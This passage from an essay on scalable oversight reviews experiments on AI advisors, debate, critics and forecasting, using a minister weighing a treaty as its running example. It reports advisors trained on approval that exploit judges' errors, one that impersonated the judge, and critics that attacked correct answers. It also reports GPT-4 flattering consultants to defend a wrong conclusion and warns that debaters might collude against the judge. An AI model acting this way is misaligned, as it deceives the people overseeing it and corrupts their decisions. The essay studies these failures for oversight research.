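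The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better than they did. The limit changed the pace and length of the AI's messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

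Readers were almost equally likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up whether few or many of the persuader's claims were false. They were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. Months later, the AI's initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

None of this shows that the AI was wrong more often than the people it beat. An advisor that knows more and explains it faster should be more persuasive to a sensible minister. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The positions concerned policy questions with no established right answers, so nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from these conversations. The conversations do show that readers would be poor at noticing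 if a persuasive advisor's facts became less reliable.

Style may also explain some of AI models' success in debates against people. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2 percent of its debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters generally gave it higher marks than its opponents for clarity, confidence and formality, but similar marks for evidence and originality.

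### A more capable model and the same judge

Greater capability alone seems to raise persuasiveness and accuracy together, unlike training for persuasion. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model raised its persuasive effect by about 1.8 points, and the larger models' claims were also more accurate.

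The pattern disappeared among commercial models, whose developers used different and undisclosed training methods. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same share as for a far smaller open model, and about 13 percentage points higher than for the much older GPT-3.5. A model's final training could affect its accuracy more than its size did.

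These comparisons concern advisors working alone. Researchers have long hoped that more capable models would also give the judge better help. Kirchner and colleagues trace part of this idea to Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on written critiques. Like debate, this approach relies on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If that holds, a more capable model should be able to find flaws in the arguments of a model like itself.

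In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how debates change with the abilities of the debaters and the judge. They paired many models and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for misleading judges as a debater and one for choosing the right side as a judge. They compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

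On a set of questions that test common misconceptions, models with greater general ability earned higher ratings as judges but not as debaters, so they were no better at misleading a given judge. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much. These results agree with Wang that the judge's own ability matters a great deal, although Engels's group did not train any model to win.

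The researchers then calculated how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one through a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed. For a gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time, they estimated a 51.7 percent chance of success with debate, and a lower chance for stronger systems. A single judge who tossed a coin between two debaters would succeed half the time, so flat debater ratings offer little reassurance if the judge starts out weak.

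Engels and colleagues assume the debaters really oppose each other, but warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Models could also be better at arguing for some kinds of position than others, whether or not those positions are true.

### The results together

| Study | What grew stronger | Help for the judge | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Advisor trained on approval | None | Advisor's accuracy barely changed, and people accepted more wrong answers |
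| Wang | Advisor trained on approval | None | Advisor's accuracy did not clearly rise and often fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Advisor trained on approval | None | Advisor's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Advisor and critic trained on approval | Critic with a word limit | Advisor's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Advisor trained for correct answers | None | Advisor's accuracy rose, and people's accuracy fell |
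| Kirchner and colleagues | Advisor trained to be correct and checkable | Training that penalised uncheckable solutions | Advisor's and people's accuracy both rose |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o told to use facts and evidence | None | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Model size, with the same training | None | Share of accurate claims rose |
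| Khan and colleagues | Consultant's persuasiveness | None | Judge's accuracy fell |
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters' persuasiveness | Opponent and verified quotations | Judge's accuracy rose |
| Engels and colleagues | Debaters' general ability | Opponent | Judge's accuracy stayed about the same |

### The best case that they separate

Selecting an advisor for the judge's approval rewards it for exploiting the judge's mistakes. These are often easier to learn than the truth because they recur across questions. The advisor in Kenton and colleagues' experiment found that it could impersonate the judge on every problem, whereas it had to work out each answer separately. A more capable advisor should find such weaknesses sooner and exploit subtler ones. The calculation about choosing among many drafts leads to the same conclusion, unless many false answers have no convincing argument for them.

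Judges may not penalize false claims. People could barely tell which persuaders were making them, so an advisor trained on human approval loses little by doing the same. Adding critics to help the judge does not remove the problem if the critics are also trained on approval. In both mathematics experiments, the critics learned to attack correct solutions, and without a word limit one of them misled the judge almost every time. Developers noticed because they had an answer key, and without one they would have seen only that the critic kept convincing the judge.

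### The best case that they do not

In all of these experiments, persuasiveness diverged from correctness because of a choice someone made about training, instructions or selection. When researchers varied only a model's size, the persuasiveness and accuracy of its claims rose together. Kirchner and colleagues showed that advisors can improve at both when developers reward them for correct and checkable work, and a judge can learn from the attempts to deceive it.

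In a debate, opponents grow more capable along with advisors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to win debates, after an earlier attempt found no significant gain. The paper argues that better debaters will lead to better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing. Kenton's group found some support for this in mathematics, where even an advisor instructed to be wrong did better by being right once it had to convince a judge.

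The evidence that persuasiveness and correctness diverge is stronger when an advisor trains on approval without an opponent, because the divergence appears with both human and model judges and on several kinds of task. The evidence against divergence is strongest when an opponent can point to something the judge can check, such as a skipped step or a quotation. The minister could not check a critic's estimate of the chip industry's lag this way. Even in mathematics, a critic was slow to learn to convince its judge of the truth.

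## Do findings from questions with known answers carry over to strategic advice?

The questions in these experiments have known answers, unlike the minister's. They also differ from hers in other ways, some of which make her task harder than the experiments suggest and some easier.

### What the experiments provided

Most debate experiments gave the judge two options, exactly one of which was right, so a judge who refuted one had established the other. The minister can sign, refuse, ask for a shorter treaty or wait for better terms, so even a very strong case against refusing only weakly supports signing. With more options, each also starts with a lower probability of being right. An argument that would raise her confidence in one of two equally likely options from 50 to 75 percent would raise her confidence in one of five from 20 to only 43 percent. Her choice is easier in one respect, because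 many of her bad options are plainly bad, whereas Khan and colleagues gave their judges the most tempting wrong answer as the alternative.

Her question may also have no single right answer. If two options are almost equally good, choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. But debate is then less useful, because there may be no lie for an opponent to expose. If signing has real advantages and real drawbacks, two advisors can argue opposite sides without either saying anything false. The minister then can't decide by finding a contradiction and has to weigh their points against each other.

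Everything relevant to a question about a short story is in the story, and a debater can search all of it. Evidence about a treaty isn't confined to one text, so no advisor can show that it has left nothing out. But the minister can look things up, which the judges in many of the experiments could not do. So she can check a particular claim more easily than those judges could, but it is harder for her to know whether the case is complete.

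The lack of verified quotations probably matters most. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in the treaty, but not that the chip industry will stay behind for ten years. Debate helped most when debaters could show the judge parts of a text she had not seen, but no advisor can show her evidence from the next ten years. An advisor could also quote many genuine clauses and still base its recommendation on an estimate that nobody can verify.

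Finally, the arguments were short. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote at most 100 words per turn, while an analysis of a treaty might run to 200 pages. A long analysis has room for sources and replies to objections, and the minister's staff can divide it among themselves. But it also has more premises that could be wrong, and its flaws are easier to miss. The extra length helps the minister only if it includes material that she or her staff can check.

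An experimenter who removed all five conditions could not score the judge. Forecasting is a useful compromise because nobody knows the answer when forecasters write down their reasons, and the evidence is open-ended, but people eventually learn the result.

### Which reasoning goes with accurate forecasts?

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and later scored the forecasts against what happened. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend.

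The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their credentials or political views did. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and readily acknowledge evidence against their own view. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields, the kind the minister needs from her advisor.

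This is some reason to think people can judge reasoning before they know the result. But Tetlock also found that the experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Audiences seem to have preferred confident, simple stories to the qualified reasoning that went with better forecasts.

Open-mindedness also led to errors. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they raised their probabilities for so many of them that the totals exceeded 100 percent. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. A minister who tries to consider every possibility could make the same mistake, since an AI advisor can write as many plausible scenarios as she will read.

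Christopher Karvetski and colleagues later used software to analyse written explanations from several forecasting tournaments (*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, 2022). The best forecasters did more to weigh conflicting considerations against each other and made more use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something usually happens. Training and teamwork, which made forecasters more accurate, also made their explanations more like those of the best forecasters.

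The minister could therefore ask how many similar treaties lasted ten years and what happened to the smaller partner's industry. But she should be careful about inferring much from the style of the answer. These studies found average differences between forecasters, which are weaker evidence about which of two arguments on one question is right. The forecasters were also not writing for a judge who rewarded these features. A language model can add a "however" and a comparison class to an argument for any conclusion, and if every advisor does so, she can learn nothing from their presence. A comparison class is still useful if she checks it, because the advisor cannot change how earlier treaties turned out.

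### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with opposing views about humanity's future could persuade each other (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Over four months, 169 people made forecasts about catastrophes and human extinction. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

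In the tournament reported by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 percent, and the median superforecaster's was 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the estimates were 3 percent and 0.38 percent, a difference of about eight times. Neither group changed its estimates much, although each had months to study the other's reasons.

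Perhaps neither group could recognise good reasons when it read them. The estimates may also have rested mainly on something other than the written reasons. Someone who thinks that predictions of doom nearly always fail can grant many points about AI and still give a very low estimate. Argument did not settle the question, even though the tournament had informed participants, plenty of time and a reward for helping others to be right.

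By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is the reading test that supplied the questions for several debate experiments.

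| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts, so they are evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI would improve. Multiplying the four ratios together would overstate the evidence, because faster progress than expected explains all four results. Fast progress is also only one premise in an argument that AI will cause extinction.

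The superforecasters were closer than the experts on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts may have expected more change of every kind, which would explain why they did better on AI than on green technology.

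Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The minister might therefore gain more from averaging several independent forecasts of the industry's lag than from choosing the one with the best argument.

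Short-range accuracy was also unrelated to what people believed about long-range risks. These track records, a kind of evidence Goldman valued highly, therefore did not show whose view of the distant future to trust. The finding comes from only 38 questions, and the next large group will resolve in 2030.

### Consultants and their AI advisor

Business cases come closer to the minister's problem, because they ask for a recommendation. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first circulated in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half of them had to advise a fictitious company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer.

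Some consultants worked alone, some could use GPT-4, and some could use GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing good prompts. Graders who did not know the right answer then rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who used AI were wrong more often, but their work looked better. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 for coherence after adjusting for differences between consultants, while right recommendations written without it scored about 6. A manager who chose between such memos by how well they were argued could easily have picked the wrong one. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 consultants without AI were wrong.

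The experiment does not show how often AI advice does harm. It had only one task of this kind, it used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and the task was chosen to make the model fail. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that they used the model's blind spots to ensure a wrong but convincing answer. They had trouble finding such a task even in 2023. An AI advisor with different blind spots could still mislead people in the same way, and the consultants had no warning of where GPT-4's were.

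The other consultants worked on 18 tasks in planning and marketing a new shoe. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 about 30 percent higher than the work of those without it. But nobody made or sold the shoe, so this figure measures the graders' approval. On the brand task, approval rose while accuracy fell, and the researchers could detect the drop in accuracy only because the case had an intended answer.

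Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing a clothing brand for investment. The model argued harder as the consultants pressed it. It first added figures and analysis that supported its original answer. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. Eventually it combined claims about its own credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership.

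*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, the same number who used GPT-4 on Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand task. The two papers therefore probably describe the same experiment, and the 72 may be the consultants who challenged the model, which would mean that most never challenged it.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model is out of date and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis when a professor attacks it. This is a fair point about the word "manipulating", since someone who is right should sometimes hold firm. But a judge needs to know whether the model holds firm more often when it is right, and the conversations provide little evidence on this because the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. If the model defends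 right and wrong answers equally hard, the minister learns nothing from its persistence. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having a separate model criticise the advice.

Researchers can measure the real outcomes of advice when many people face similar decisions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya access to AI-generated business advice. The stronger entrepreneurs benefited and the weaker ones tended to do worse, possibly because the stronger ones were better at telling which suggestions suited their business. The researchers could estimate the average effect of the advice by comparing these entrepreneurs with others who didn't receive it, but a government with one treaty has no such comparison group.

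### When a premise states a goal

Each of these studies had a goal that everyone accepted, such as predicting an event or finding the brand with the most potential. The case for the treaty also depends on the value judgment that growth is worth some loss of independence, so it is not obvious what it would mean for the recommendation to be correct.

In one sense, the recommendation is correct if signing is the best way to reach the stated goal, which is a factual claim even if nobody ever observes whether it was true. In another sense, it is correct if it serves the goals of the people it is for. The advisor can be wrong about those goals, and the minister knows more about them than the advisor does, although she is also responsible for the voters' goals. Philosophers disagree about whether there are also correct answers to what people ought to value, and if there are, no experimenter has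 an established set of them to grade advice against.

A judge can still check much of such an argument. David Hume pointed out that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do. If the advisor gives only facts and forecasts but still tells the minister to sign, its argument must rely on an unstated goal. She can ask the advisor to state that goal plainly. If the answer is "the long-term national interest", she should ask again, because an advisor could claim that almost any policy serves it.

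The minister can also ask how the recommendation depends on the weight given to each goal. Suppose the treaty would add half a percentage point to annual growth and raise the share of chips that come from the neighbour by 20 points. Signing is worthwhile only if she would accept more than 40 points of dependence for each point of growth. If the treaty would add only a fifth of a point, the threshold rises to 100 points. Experts can criticise the forecasts that determine the threshold, but the minister decides whether the country should accept the exchange. An advisor helps her more by giving her the threshold than by choosing a weight without telling her and reporting only the result.

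Another test is whether she would apply the same weight to other decisions. If it would also justify selling the neighbour the country's largest port, and she would never agree to that, then either she does not accept the weight or she has a reason for treating ports differently. The test does not prove the recommendation wrong, but if she has such a reason, she has to state it.

A second advisor may help to expose a hidden goal, since an opponent gains by pointing out that the case for signing ignores dependence. But whether the opponent raises that point is also affected by what the advisors expect the judge to like. Some of Carro and colleagues' models switched sides on contested questions when given the judge's opinion. Advisors competing for the approval of a minister who strongly favors growth might both accept growth as the goal and argue only about how to achieve it.

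### Research that people can only think about

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He includes parts of alignment research, such as identifying ways that future systems could become dangerous.

The category depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because it made predictions that physicists could test. A forecast for 2050 belongs in the category even though it has a true answer, because the answer will come too late to help people evaluate the forecast.

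Carlsmith's discussion supports an optimistic reading. His immediate aim is to get AI systems to do research as well as the best human experts. This requires evaluators to recognise good work, but they don't always need to know the truth. For example, analytic philosophers often agree that an objection is strong even when they disagree about the conclusion. Carlsmith also finds current models decent at philosophy, and better at it than most smart undergraduates.

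He suggests several ways to test methods of judging such work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a method such as debate helps people find them. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and score its forecasts of later events. They could also build a simulated society and check advice about its policies by running the simulation. If AI systems first became good at research that experiments can check, they could run very many of these tests.

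The pessimistic reading starts from people's weak record of reaching agreement in such fields. Carlsmith notes that philosophy has made its clearest progress in the parts that most resemble proof. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who complained that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky considers both himself and Christiano honest, and he asks how effective altruists could check the claims of AI systems that might be lying.

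*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model. Initially, the researchers' ratings agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Among ratings held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68 percent. This figure compares researchers from different pairs who had discussed the same proposals separately, so the rise was not just partners giving in to each other.

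For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the confident ratings differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these was 77 percent, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time. Discussion and a filter for confidence made expert judgement noticeably more consistent, but the filter also removed the close calls, where a judge arguably needs the most help. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the experts could also have agreed on the wrong ones.

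Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, mainly because he expects the next steps in automating alignment research to need mostly experimental work. He worries more about the conceptual work. His proposed tests share a weakness with the debate experiments because each uses a question that somebody can eventually answer. People can plant only the kinds of mistake they already understand, and a simulated society is simpler than a real one.

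Researchers could try his method on the minister's kind of problem. They could give advisors only the documents available before some old treaties and ask judges to assess the arguments for and against signing. The judges would need to be unaware of how those treaties turned out. This would show whether judges can pick out the arguments whose forecasts came true, but not whether the countries that signed would have done better by refusing.
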